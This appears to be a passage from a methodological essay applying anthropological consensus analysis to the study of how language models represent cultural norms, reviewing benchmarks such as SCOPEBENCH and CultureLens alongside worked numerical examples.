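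Someone also has to decide which changes to a prompt are incidental. Khan and colleagues had models compare job application letters as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. They treated the role as a trivial detail, but it changed the models' preferences on some dimensions. In Goodenough's account of duties, a manager and an applicant have different social identities and owe each other different things, so they might reasonably want different letters. People may also answer a combative interviewer differently. But the order of the options should make little difference to what anyone thinks about presents. Members of the community could judge which changes ought to matter before the researcher tests any model. People are sensitive to wording too, so the researcher should also calculate persistence for human respondents.

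### Choosing informants

Models can imitate individuals better if researchers give them more than a demographic description. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) built simulated respondents from real people's interviews and survey answers, and predicted the same people's answers to 150 questions from an American social survey. Interviews alone gave 69.4% accuracy, and interviews combined with surveys gave 72.8%. Demographic descriptions gave 60.4%, barely better than choosing the most common answer every time (59.3%). Simulated respondents like these can preserve some of the differences between people, but researchers have to interview those people first.

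The right choice of informants depends on what the researcher wants their agreement to show.

| Informants | What their agreement can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| repeated runs of one prompt | how firmly a model favours an answer | whether another wording would change it |
| rewordings for one model | whether the answer survives changes in wording | whether any community shares it |
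| demographic personas | whether the model gives different groups the same answer | whether members of those groups would agree |
| models from different developers | whether the answer is common among models | whether they learned it from the same text |
| simulations of interviewed people | whether the simulated people appear to share an answer | whether the real people do |
| community members | whether a shared answer key exists | whether a model knows it |

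The safest way to find out whether a model knows a community's norms is to estimate the answer key from community members alone and then score each model against it. Each model should count as one informant, with its answers averaged over seeds, wordings and option orders. Researchers should keep negative scores, report refusals separately, and compare the model with the whole range of human scores. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) makes a similar case for opinion research, where researchers can use a random sample of people to measure how far a model's predictions are from real answers.

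Pothugunta and Lalor's joint analysis came fairly close to this design, because the 60 model rows were a small minority in a typical national sample. The risk is much greater in a study of a small community, where 60 runs could easily outnumber the people and replace their answer key with the model's. Such a study also has less need for simulated informants, because a few people who know the domain well can be enough.

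## When the data contain more than one culture

A few well-informed people are enough only if they all know the same answers. The consensus model assumes that each question has one correct answer for everyone in the sample, and researchers use the eigenvalue ratio to check this. A small invented example shows which samples with more than one culture still pass the check.

### Ten informants and two answer keys

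Ten people answer a long list of yes-or-no questions about visiting. Six grew up in one tradition and four in another, and each has a competence of 0.8 in their own. The traditions agree on half of the questions, such as whether a guest should thank the host, and give opposite answers to the rest, such as whether to open a present in front of the giver.

Two people from the same tradition have a corrected agreement of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. Two people from different traditions also reach 0.64 on the shared half of the questions, but they reach −0.64 on the opposed half, so their agreement over the whole questionnaire is zero. The agreement matrix therefore splits into two blocks, each with its own factor, whose eigenvalue is 0.64 times the number of people in the block. With six people in one block and four in the other, the eigenvalues are 3.84 and 2.56. Their ratio is 1.5, well below the usual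 threshold of 3, so the researcher can see that a single-culture model does not fit the data.

| Split | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 1.0 | fails |
| 6–4 | 3.84 | 2.56 | 1.5 | fails |
| 7–3 | 4.48 | 1.92 | 2.3 | fails |
| 8–2 | 5.12 | 1.28 | 4.0 | passes |
| 9–1 | 5.76 | 0.64 | 9.0 | passes |

The ratio here is just the size of the larger group divided by the size of the smaller one, so a minority of up to a quarter of the sample goes unnoticed. (These figures put each person's squared competence on the diagonal of the matrix. With ones there, the 9–1 split gives a ratio of about 6, which still passes.)

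In the 9–1 sample, the tenth person agrees with the others no more often than chance. The method therefore gives this person a competence of zero and their answers no weight, as it would for someone who guessed every answer. Asking the questions again on another day would distinguish the two, because this person would repeat about 90% of their answers and a guesser would repeat about half.

Larger groups can also disappear if they disagree about less. When two groups of equal size share a proportion *s* of their answer keys, the ratio is

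$$\frac{s}{1-s}$$

Two equal groups that oppose each other on one question in ten therefore give a ratio of 9, the same as the sample with a single dissenter.

Disagreements on only a few questions can matter a great deal. Sibley, Hruschka and colleagues (2009), in *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh*, asked 149 people 234 yes-or-no questions about bleeding after childbirth. Among the 135 lay women and traditional birth attendants, the eigenvalue ratio was 5.5 and nobody had a negative score. The other 14 people were skilled attendants, such as doctors and midwives, and their answers differed significantly from the lay women's on only 20 questions. For example, 84% of the lay women but none of the skilled attendants said that evil spirits cause life-threatening bleeding. On another of these questions, 93% of the skilled attendants but 26% of the lay women said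 that the mother should breastfeed at once if her womb fails to contract.

Sibley and colleagues left the skilled attendants out of the consensus test. Including them would probably have changed the ratio very little, since they were a tenth of the sample and differed on a tenth of the questions. The researchers found the differences because they already knew who had which training and compared the groups question by question.

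### How much sharing a culture needs

Anthropologists had long known that their informants disagreed. In 1987 Roy D'Andrade called it a "minor scandal" that his colleagues defined culture as shared knowledge and then found considerable disagreement about most of it.

Written accounts of the same people can also conflict. *Arutam and Cultural Change* (Boster, 2003) traces conflicting descriptions of the idea of *arutam* among Jivaroan peoples, including the Aguaruna, with whom Boster worked. He argues that it is more useful to treat the differences as cultural variation than to pick one account as correct, because ethnographers recorded the accounts in very different historical circumstances. A language model may have been trained on several such accounts and may mix descriptions from different periods.

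Aunger went further and argued that consensus analysis cannot reliably identify a group's shared beliefs. He had asked 450 people from several ethnic groups in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which foods they avoided. He repeated the analysis on different parts of the data, for instance without the youngest informants or with only some of the questions. The answer key changed significantly each time, and so did the estimates of individuals' competence. Answer keys from random samples of different sizes within one ethnic group varied almost as much as those from different ethnic groups.

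Aunger also asked how many people must hold a belief before it counts as cultural. Any cut-off, whether 51%, 75% or 90%, is arbitrary, and every custom starts with only one person following it. He preferred to call a belief cultural if people learn it from one another, however many hold it. An ethnographer would then describe a group by its whole distribution of beliefs.

Defenders of consensus analysis think it helps researchers study variation. Weller says the results can help show whether informants form one group or several, and Romney maintained that detailed work on differences within a culture depends on estimates of competence. Aunger answered that estimating competence means comparing each person with an idealised group, when researchers could compare people directly with one another.

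The Ituri results are less damaging than they first appear. If the ethnic groups had similar food rules, samples from different groups would vary little more than samples from a single group. If young people believe different things, removing them should change the answer key. Aunger also acknowledged that some of his procedures broke the unwritten rules of consensus research. Still, a researcher who reports one answer key from one sample cannot know how much it depends on who was sampled, so repeating the analysis on subsamples is worth the small effort.

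Aunger's definition of culture also fits social norms less well than beliefs about food. A host may have learned from a grandmother never to open a present before midnight, but this is not a norm unless other people expect it. Aunger's warning about power does apply to norms, because a consensus can benefit some people at others' expense. Daughters-in-law, for example, may know who is supposed to serve the tea and still resent the rule.

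### Models with several answer keys

In 2012 Royce Anders and William Batchelder published a version of the consensus model for true-or-false questions that allows more than one answer key. The researcher fits the model with one key, then with two, and so on, and generates artificial answers from each fitted model. The researcher then looks for the smallest number of keys whose artificial answers have eigenvalues similar to those of the real data.

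Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, set out a related model for ratings. Each informant *i* belongs to one group, Ω<sub>i</sub>, and judges question *k* according to that group's answer, *T*, plus a random error:

$$Y_{ik} = T_{\Omega_i k} + \varepsilon_{ik}$$

The errors are larger for difficult questions and smaller for competent informants. The model then allows for people's habits with rating scales, such as avoiding the ends or leaning towards "appropriate".

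To see how such models assign people to groups, suppose the researcher already knows both traditions' answers about visiting. A new informant with a competence of 0.8 gives their own tradition's answer 90% of the time, so each answer to a question on which the traditions disagree multiplies the odds by 9 in favour of the tradition it matches. If both memberships were equally likely at the start, someone who gives the majority tradition's answer to four of these questions and the minority tradition's answer to one has odds of 9⁴ ÷ 9, or 729 to 1, of belonging to the majority. Questions on which the traditions agree don't change the odds.

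In practice the keys are unknown too, so the software must estimate the keys and the memberships together. This requires several people from each group and enough questions on which the groups differ. The software cannot show that the lone dissenter in the 9–1 sample belongs to a second culture, because any one person's answers would perfectly fit a key made for that person alone. With an 8–2 split, the two minority informants match each other on about 82% of the opposed questions, which hints that a second key exists.

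Gürkan and Suchow extended this approach in two ways. First, their model lets the data determine how many groups are large enough to matter, instead of fixing the number in advance. It uses a stick-breaking process, in which each new group takes part of the population that remains. Second, the model replaces each group's list of answers with a rule. A pretrained neural network turns an item into a vector, and each group has its own weights for turning that vector into an answer. The model can therefore predict a group's answer about an item that none of its members have rated, and its predictions generalised well to new items across judgements of risks, healthy foods, leaders, faces and jokes.

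Such a rule might predict what people in each tradition would do with a half-open gift bag. But every group has to use the same vectors, so no group's key can include a distinction that the network never learned. The risk is greater if the informants are language models, because they may have missed the same distinction.

These models also assume that each person answers from only one answer key. Bunce (2020) calls the ability to deal successfully with people under both one's own group's norms and another's "cross-cultural competence", and compares it to bilingualism. An Indonesian nurse working in Germany may know both rules about presents, and her answer may depend on whom she imagines as the guest. In *When there is more than one answer key*, Hruschka, Sibley and colleagues distinguish how far a person draws on each cultural model from how many models there are.

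### Why runs of a model are not respondents

A language model is more like the nurse than like a crowd, but it has learned from far more than two traditions. Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two pairs of friends are stranded on two islands, with one friend from each pair on each island, and take turns talking over a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in both conversations and starts replying in place of one island. It can keep both conversations going without knowing there are two pairs. When a third pair arrives with its own shared history, the octopus has no pattern for them and will probably reply in someone else's style.

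A formula makes the comparison more precise. If the training text comes from several populations *g*, the probability that a model gives answer *a* to question *q* under prompt *x* is roughly

$$P(a \mid q,x) = \sum_g w_g(q,x)\,p_g(a \mid q)$$

Here *p<sub>g</sub>* is how often population *g* would give the answer, and *w<sub>g</sub>* is the weight the prompt gives to that population. The weights add up to one. A persona prompt is meant to push one weight close to one. The formula can be useful even if the model doesn't store a list of populations, but it ignores the effect of post-training.

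The researcher observes only the left side. If a model says "later" 70% of the time, each row of this table explains it equally well:

| Weights of A and B | A says "later" | B says "later" | Model says "later" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| any | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The groups might disagree with each other, be divided internally, or be identical, and there could be three groups or fifty. The disagreement might also come from details the question leaves open, such as whether the giver is a friend or the boss. *Repertoires, Not Scores* would count that kind of variation as competence. More runs will measure the 70% more precisely, but they won't help decide between these explanations.

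With people, a researcher can separate the groups because each person brings the same background to every question. When each question gets a fresh run of a model, the background can change from one question to the next. Suppose a model gives the two visiting traditions weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and its answers within each tradition are as accurate as the ten people's. On the shared questions, two rows of runs have a corrected agreement of 0.64, as before. On the opposed questions, every row gives the larger tradition's answer 58% of the time, so the corrected agreement is only about 0.03. Averaged over both kinds of question, the agreement is 0.33 for every pair of rows. With ones on the diagonal, ten such rows give an eigenvalue ratio of 6 on a long questionnaire, which passes the test, while ten people divided 6–4 between the same traditions give 1.4, which fails it.

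Asking all the questions in one conversation could restore the link, since the model's earlier answers become part of the prompt and may keep the weights on one tradition. But a model that just generates answers consistent with its earlier ones would also produce linked answers, and the resulting groups might not match any real community.

Human survey data provide a better way to estimate each group's weight. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other would open a present later, and a model answers "later" 58% of the time, the first group's weight must be (0.58 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 0.6. The researcher can repeat this for other questions. If the weights vary widely, or one is above 1, a fixed mixture of these two groups does not describe the model's answers.

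### Changing the developer and the language

The language of a prompt is one obvious influence on how much weight each culture gets in a model's answers. *MAKIEval* (2025) compares the cultural items, such as dishes, that a model names when asked about countries in different languages. The three larger models scored only around 0.2 for similarity across languages. ChatGPT's lists of foods were more alike between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean, so the prompt's language seems to add some regional perspective.

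In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answers follow its developer's country or the language of the prompt. They gave eight tasks to American and Chinese models in English and Chinese, with 100 runs for each combination. GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 handled the text and picture descriptions, and the companies' image generators did the drawing. Hu and colleagues took the human patterns from earlier psychology studies. The table shows average scores for five of the measures.

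| Measure | Where people score higher | US models | Chinese models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects drawn in a landscape | East Asia | 11.53 | 8.10 | 8.91 | 10.71 |
| Objects mentioned in a scene | East Asia | 8.66 | 12.31 | 10.90 | 10.06 |
| Blaming the group for a problem | East Asia | 2.81 | 3.17 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Pairing things by relationship | East Asia | 8.10 | 6.04 | 7.04 | 7.10 |
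| Wanting to feel excited | United States | 4.00 | 4.65 | 4.52 | 4.12 |

Blaming the group is the only measure that follows the human pattern in both comparisons, by developer and by language. On each of the other measures, at least one comparison shows no difference or a reversal. In the pairing task, for example, people in East Asia more often match a seagull with the sky than with a dog, but the American model chose the sky more often than the Chinese model did.

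In that task, the Chinese model scored 6.78 in English and 5.30 in Chinese. Since every condition had the same number of runs, the averages imply that the American model scored about 7.3 in English and 8.9 in Chinese. Switching from English to Chinese therefore lowered the Chinese model's score and raised the American model's, each by about one and a half points, so a single set of language effects cannot describe both models. The average shows almost no effect of language because the two changes nearly cancel.

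Hu and colleagues propose that language models have a "Machine Culture" of their own, produced by mixed training data and post-training. They describe it as a statistical regularity in outputs, with no beliefs or values behind it. This is far from Goodenough's definition, which requires members who can judge whether conduct is acceptable. The evidence about national origin is thin because the study had only one company per country, so any difference between OpenAI and Baidu would look like a difference between the United States and China. The comparisons of drawing with describing are also partly comparisons of separate models from the same company.

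One result counts strongly against a pure mixture of populations. When Hu and colleagues asked ERNIE 4.5 in English how often it would ideally like to feel calm and similar emotions, each of the 100 runs averaged 5, the maximum score. The variance of a mixture can't be smaller than the average variance within its component groups, and people in every country differ in how calm they want to be, so something must have removed the variation. Hu and colleagues attribute this to post-training on human ratings, which is plausible, but they did not test the model as it was before that training.

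### Which countries go together

A different approach is to name the countries and study how a model relates them to one another. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, does this for eight models, nine domains and 170 countries. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), a summary of the work by the university MBZUAI, explains the procedure. The researchers ask a model the same question about each country and record its probabilities for every possible answer. They then use these probabilities to calculate how similar each pair of countries is. The result is a matrix like the agreement matrix of consensus analysis, with countries in place of informants.

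Two numbers summarise the matrix. Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns it contains. Its usual formula uses each eigenvalue's share of the total, *p<sub>i</sub>*:

$$ER = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

For the ten informants, the 6–4 split has an effective rank of 1.96 and the 9–1 split has one of 1.38, so this measure registers the lone dissenter slightly. The other number, the spectral gap ratio, is high when countries largely resemble one another. The researchers expected four kinds of domain:

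| Example | Distinct patterns | Similarity between countries |
|---|---|---|
| house numbers | few | high |
| religion | few | low, with separate blocs |
| food | many | high, with regional clusters |
| currency | many | low |

All eight models treated each country's cuisine as unique to that country, like its currency. The researchers suggest that models learn national dishes as stereotyped labels and miss the ingredients that neighbouring countries share. Size did not help, since an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion-parameter version. The study tested only openly downloadable models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

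The human comparison only partly supports the conclusion about food. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They ranked convenience foods among the least variable, but national dishes among the most, along with currency. The models' mistake is therefore clearest for everyday food. The ranking also can't show whether answers cluster by region, which is the pattern the models supposedly missed.

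Models with more human-like scores on the two numbers also performed better in a practical test. Six models recommended recipes to users simulated by GPT-4o, based on the breakfast habits of ten volunteers. Over 1,200 conversations, the Llama models, which had the more human-like structure, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. Six models is a small sample for establishing a general relationship, and the volunteers who reviewed the conversations found the recipes repetitive.

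Models have some regional structure in their internal representations, even if their answers about food don't show it. Arif and colleagues measured the distances between the internal vectors for 75 countries in each of three models. Vectors for countries in the same world region were about a quarter closer together than those for countries in different regions, and the overall arrangement was much the same in all three models. This agreement might reflect real cultural similarity, or just how often writers mention neighbouring countries together.

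### How far a norm reaches

A model can describe a norm correctly but misidentify whom it applies to. In *SCOPEBENCH*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models for this error on 3,323 norms. They labelled 2,348 as specific to a community, using material from 49 countries, and 975 as universal. They call the error "scope inflation" when a model treats a specific norm as universal, "scope deflation" when it treats a universal norm as local, and "scope displacement" when it assigns a norm to the wrong community.

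When models labelled each norm as universal or specific, inflation never exceeded 8%, but deflation ranged from 0.2% for Llama 4 Scout to 70% for GPT-4.1. The pattern reversed when the researchers asked, one country at a time, whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture. Deflation then stayed below 2%, while inflation reached 33%. Llama 4 Scout, which had been nearly perfect at recognising universal norms, now made an inflation error on 32% of the specific ones.

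Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. In the country-by-country version, a yes for any country other than the one the norm came from counts as inflation. Liang and colleagues give the example of not standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, which they attribute to China, where the gesture recalls funerals. People in Japan avoid it for a similar reason, so a model that correctly said yes to both countries would still be marked wrong. All 21 models made more of these errors with countries from the same region than with distant ones. Liang and colleagues interpret this as imprecise knowledge of cultural boundaries, but neighbouring countries that share customs would produce the same pattern.

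The same problem affects another test, in which GPT-5.5 wrote statements with the wrong scope and then judged how other models responded to them. It judged 29% to 51% of responses "harmful", excluding one model that mostly refused. This usually meant that the model had accepted the statement. Models rarely accepted inflated norms (2 to 17%) but often accepted norms moved to a neighbouring country (41 to 71%). Some of those statements were probably true. If the rule about setting presents aside came from Indonesia and the statement assigned it to Malaysia, a model would be right to accept it.

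Models accepted statements that presented a universal norm as local more often than any other kind, at rates of 44 to 87%. Much depends on the wording of these statements, because it is true that people in a given country condemn torture, and false only that the norm is limited to that country. Accuracy at labelling norms had almost no correlation (0.09) with the rate of harmful responses, so a model's labels are a poor guide to what it will accept in conversation.

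Calling a norm "universal" in this study is also partly a moral judgement. Some of the norms come from human-rights documents, which set out what should bind everyone, whether or not everyone agrees. But about two thirds come from existing safety and ethics datasets, one of which collects rules of thumb partly from Reddit. A model that labels such a rule local may sometimes be correct. Reviewers also discarded nearly a quarter of the candidate norms because they could not agree on a label, which removed many of the norms whose reach people dispute.

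### Countries as cultures

Nearly all of these studies use countries as their units, because surveys and guidebooks do. Pothugunta and Lalor separated countries by ethnic mix, but still estimated one answer key for each country. Saha and colleagues point out that culture can form around any combination of region, religion, age, occupation or interest, and give dog lovers in Albuquerque as an example. Most of these groups will be small, and almost everyone belongs to at least one that the training text barely covers.

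National borders do correspond to some differences. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) found that the broad cultural zone a person comes from helped explain how they rated the safety of content, even after accounting for standard demographics. They estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets were culturally sensitive, meaning that a less culturally varied group of raters would probably have misclassified them as safe. But these zones group many countries together. Weller reports that Romney and colleagues also replaced the six usual continental regions with nine based on similarities in social structure and practice.

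*BLEnD* (2024) compares how people in different countries, and in some regions within countries, answer questions about everyday life. The most similar answers came from Indonesia and its province of West Java, and from two pairs of countries separated by the Atlantic: the United States and the United Kingdom, and Spain and Mexico. Northern Nigeria shared the fewest answers with Greece, Ethiopia and South Korea. Without a matching sample from southern Nigeria, the data can't show whether Nigerians share one answer key or have several.

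A researcher who wants to know how well a model understands Nigerian manners should therefore recruit people from each region or community that might have its own norms. If their average competence is about 0.7, nine or ten people from each would usually be enough for yes-or-no questions, but one from each would be too few to detect the minorities' norms. The researcher can fit statistical models with one answer key and with several, and see whether the resulting groups follow region, religion, age or something unexpected. The questions on which the keys differ are then the most informative ones for testing the language model. If the researcher specifies only "Nigeria" in the prompt and the model gives one group's answers to nearly all of these questions, the prompt has elicited that group's norms without naming the group.

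## Whether elicited norms guide what a model does

A researcher who finds the right group and recovers its answer key still knows only what its members accept as correct. A host can answer every question about presents correctly and still break the norm by opening one at the door. Anthropologists can measure both what people know about a norm and how closely they follow it. With a language model, researchers can also use internal states as evidence.

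### Knowing a rule and living by it

The anthropologist Melford Spiro described four stages through which a norm becomes part of a person. *The Domestication of Machismo in Brazil* (Dengah, Dressler and Falcão, 2024) summarises them: people first encounter the norm, then learn it without acting on it, then make it part of how they think and behave, and finally treat it as part of who they are. Critics objected to the image of norms sinking deeper, and pointed out that it doesn't fit some kinds of knowledge, such as habits people pick up without instruction.

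A person's competence score in the consensus model does not show which stage they have reached. Henderson, Dressler and colleagues (2023), in *Distance from a cultural model of substance use risk, internalization, and self-stigma*, note that a high score does not show whether the knowledge matters to the person. They borrow Gatewood's distinction between "knowledge of" something and "knowledge for" doing something.

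William Dressler's measure of the second kind is cultural consonance, which is how closely people's own beliefs and behaviour match the shared model. *What You Know, What You Do, and How You Feel* (Dressler, Balieiro and dos Santos, 2018) measured it in the Brazilian city of Ribeirão Preto, using answer keys built from free lists, pile sorts and a consensus analysis. The lifestyle key included 14 possessions and 7 leisure activities that residents considered important for a good life. A person who owned 12 of the possessions and regularly did 5 of the activities would score 17/21, or 0.81. For social support, people ranked seven possible helpers, such as family and friends, for each of nine problems. Their consonance was the correlation between their ranking and the shared one. For family life, they said how far they agreed with 18 statements about their own families.

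Dressler and his co-authors measured both competence and consonance for 64 people in five domains. The two were significantly correlated only for social support, at 0.64. That correlation may be largely due to the method, because both scores came from ranking sources of help, once for people in general and once for oneself. Knowledge and conduct could still be related in the other four domains. With 64 people, a correlation below about 0.25 would not be significant, and competence in family life varied too little to predict much.

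Consonance was also more strongly correlated with psychological distress (−0.67 overall) than two combined measures of competence were (−0.31 and −0.23). Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. One consonance item was "I feel that I have achieved success in my life", and a depressed person is unlikely to agree with that, whatever their culture.

People can fall short of a norm because they lack the means. For example, someone may know that a good life includes a car but be unable to afford one. Language models have no possessions, but a model that has to plan a party in fifty words may leave out the presents because of the word limit.

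A researcher can score a model on competence, which is how well its responses match the answer key from community members, and on consonance, which is the share of the norms in that key that the model follows in tasks that never mention them.

### Copyediting, tipping and buying fruit

In *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues (2025) studied conduct by giving 30 small everyday tasks to 100 people in the United States and to six models, with 100 runs per model. One task was to copyedit a note "to reflect proper grammar". The note contained slang from the Pittsburgh region, such as "yinz" for "you all". The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is more useful as an example of a testing method than as evidence about current systems.

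| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the regional slang when copyediting | 76% | 70–100% for three models, 6% for Llama 3, never for Gemini 1.5 or Claude |
| Average restaurant tip | 19.1% | from 9.0% (GPT-3.5) to 18.9% (Gemini 1.5) |
| Buy fruit at a farmers' market, not a cheaper chain | 76% | always for Claude, at most 5% for the others |
| Pay more at a shop that doesn't sell customer data | 70% | always, for all six |
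| Suggest English as a Spanish speaker's next language | 56% | never, for all six |

On 21 of the 30 tasks, all six models differed significantly from the human participants, but that count exaggerates how unusual the models were. If one participant had done the copyediting task 100 times, that person would probably have kept "yinz" nearly every time or almost never, and so would also have differed significantly from a group that split 76 to 24. A fairer test would be whether a model's usual choice falls within the range of individual people's choices.

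Most of these choices also aren't governed by social norms. Nobody expects Americans to buy fruit at a farmers' market, even if three quarters of them say they would. Tipping, however, is a norm in the United States, where GPT-3.5's average tip of 9% would be considered low. When Arunasalam and colleagues later told the models that they were in Japan, where tipping is rude, the tips fell only slightly. But the task was to calculate a total that included a tip, so leaving no tip would have meant rejecting part of the request. A better test would be to ask the model for help paying the bill and see whether it mentions a tip.

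The study measured what models did but didn't ask them what the norms were. If asked, GPT-3.5 might have given 20% as the customary tip and still tipped 9%, or it might have given the wrong figure for the custom. Those two failures call for different explanations, and telling them apart requires asking a model both what the norm is and what it would do in a situation where that norm applies.

### Choosing the right conduct and recommending it

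CultureLens, a benchmark by Arif and colleagues, tests the same norms in two ways. Its 9,261 scenarios cover 75 countries. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, extracted norms from the Cultural Atlas and wrote a situation for each one, along with a true and a false statement of the norm and two possible responses. In the first test, the model under study chose between the two responses. In the second, it wrote its own advice, and two other language models judged whether it fitted the documented norm.

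The researchers also varied whether the prompt included the country, the norm, both or neither. One version paired the country with the opposite of its real norm, for example that people in Indonesia open presents immediately. The figures below are percentages of answers that matched the Cultural Atlas.

| Prompt includes | Llama chose | Llama wrote | Gemma chose | Gemma wrote | Qwen chose | Qwen wrote |
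|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| situation only | 69.9 | 43.7 | 77.8 | 40.4 | 75.9 | 51.9 |
| country | 75.6 | 58.2 | 83.7 | 63.2 | 87.3 | 74.5 |
| true norm | 85.6 | 76.0 | 97.8 | 77.4 | 95.3 | 82.4 |
| country and true norm | 93.4 | 92.6 | 98.1 | 93.1 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| country and false norm | 36.0 | 17.6 | 29.1 | 16.2 | 44.0 | 42.9 |

When told only the country, the models chose the documented behaviour in 75.6 to 87.3% of cases but recommended it in their own words in only 58.2 to 74.5%. Arif and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice scores overstate how well models do when they answer freely. The raw scores do, but guessing can explain much of the gap. Correcting for guessing with the consensus model lowers the three multiple-choice scores to about 51, 67 and 75%, compared with 58, 63 and 75% for the written answers.

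The correction is rough because it assumes that a model that can't identify the answer picks each option equally often. The models matched the guide 70 to 78% of the time before they were told the country, so general good manners or the wording of the options must have revealed some answers. Gemma still shows a gap between choosing and advising when the prompt states only a value, such as the importance of not offending others. It chose correctly 94% of the time, or 88% after correction, but wrote suitable advice only 61% of the time.

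Averages also can't show whether a model relies on the same norms for both kinds of answer. Llama chose correctly in 75.6% of the scenarios and wrote suitable advice in 58.2%. It could have done both in anywhere from 33.8% to 58.2% of them. Dressler's comparison of competence with consonance has a similar weakness because it correlates people's overall scores without checking whether they follow the particular norms they know.

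In both tests, the model still answers a question about the norm. In the written one, it says what the host should do with the gift, which is more like answering an essay question than being a host.

### The Anglophone default

When the prompt named no country, the models' written advice fitted Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points better than it fitted the other countries. Naming the country cut the difference to between 7 and 9 points. An earlier study of values, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), found a similar leaning. Five GPT models answered most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. For the three newest of those models, naming a country brought the answers closer to that country's survey results in 71 to 81% of cases.

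Arif and colleagues also found signs of the default inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers make up the model's internal state. The researchers recorded this state just before the answer began, with and without a country named in the prompt, and measured how much it changed. Naming the United States changed it least in all three models. The more a country's name changed the state, the more it tended to improve the advice, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.65 across the 75 countries.

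An English-speaking default is partly reasonable, because every prompt was in English. The Cultural Atlas may also enlarge the gap, because it is an Australian guide, and writers explaining Indonesia to Australians will naturally pick out the customs that Australians would get wrong. A guide to Australia for Indonesian readers might make the same models look less Anglophone.

Because CultureLens relies on one guide, it also scores only one version of a custom as correct, even when the custom varies within a country. Three people rated how well a sample of the scenarios reflected the documented norms, with an average rating of 4.79 out of 5. This checks DeepSeek's reading of the guide, but not whether people in the 75 countries would agree with the guide.

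### How a false statement displaces the answer

In the last row of the CultureLens table, where the models had first read a false statement about the named country, Llama and Gemma gave suitable advice less than a fifth of the time, and all three models chose the wrong option more often than not. Deferring to the user can be reasonable, since their family or region may have a different custom, but a knowledgeable adviser would at least mention the conflict. Of the answers that didn't match the guide, only 5% of Llama's, 8% of Gemma's and 14% of Qwen's expressed any doubt.

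To find out when the models settled on an answer, Arif and colleagues trained probes. A linear probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

Here the *h*s are the numbers in the state, and the researcher fits the *w*s to examples whose outcome is known. The probe predicted whether the model would resist the false norm, using only the model's state before it began to reply. Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen case of resistance scores higher than a randomly chosen case of compliance, so guessing would score 0.5. The probes reached 0.79 for Llama, 0.84 for Gemma and 0.92 for Qwen. Similar probes given only the words of the prompt scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

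A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so the researchers tested for use by changing the model's processing. Attention lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it processes later ones. With a technique called attention knockout, the researchers blocked the part of the text where the answer forms from drawing on the false statement, and let everything else run normally. The technique didn't suit Qwen's design, so the figures below cover only Llama and Gemma. They show the percentage of answers that matched the guide despite the false statement.

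| Intervention | Llama, had been right | Gemma, had been right | Llama, had been wrong | Gemma, had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 25.5 | 17.6 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| statement blocked in a few middle layers | 66.0 | 73.2 | 20.0 | 28.9 |
| statement blocked in all layers | 88.9 | 85.7 | 13.9 | 25.8 |

The first two columns cover scenarios where the model had given suitable advice when given only the country, and the last two cover scenarios where it hadn't. Blocking the statement restored most of the suitable advice in the first group and added little in the second. Arif and colleagues infer that the models kept their knowledge of the country but the false norm overrode it.

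The knockout results are less informative about stored knowledge than they sound. A prompt does not change a model's weights, so whatever the model learned in training is still there after it reads a false sentence. Blocking a sentence in every layer is also close to deleting it, so a model that answered well without the sentence should do so again. The results don't show whether the model worked out the Indonesian custom and then discarded it, or read the false statement and never worked out the custom at all.

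Blocking the false statement only in Llama's middle layers, 12 to 15, had 73% of the effect of blocking it in every layer. In Gemma, blocking it only in layers 18 to 23 had 86% of the full effect. Blocking it in a band of later layers did not help. The false statement therefore affects the answer mainly at one stage of processing, and true statements affect it at the same stage.

How the prompt presented a false norm strongly affected whether the models resisted it. When the prompt attributed the norm to a guide to local customs, they resisted it only 5 to 7.5% of the time. When the user added a doubt about it, resistance rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. The researchers say that doubt restores much of a model's knowledge, but Qwen's 91% is well above the 74.5% it scored across the benchmark when the prompt gave only the country. Qwen may have treated the doubt as a sign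 that the norm was false. Adding the same doubt to true norms would show how often Qwen rejects those too.

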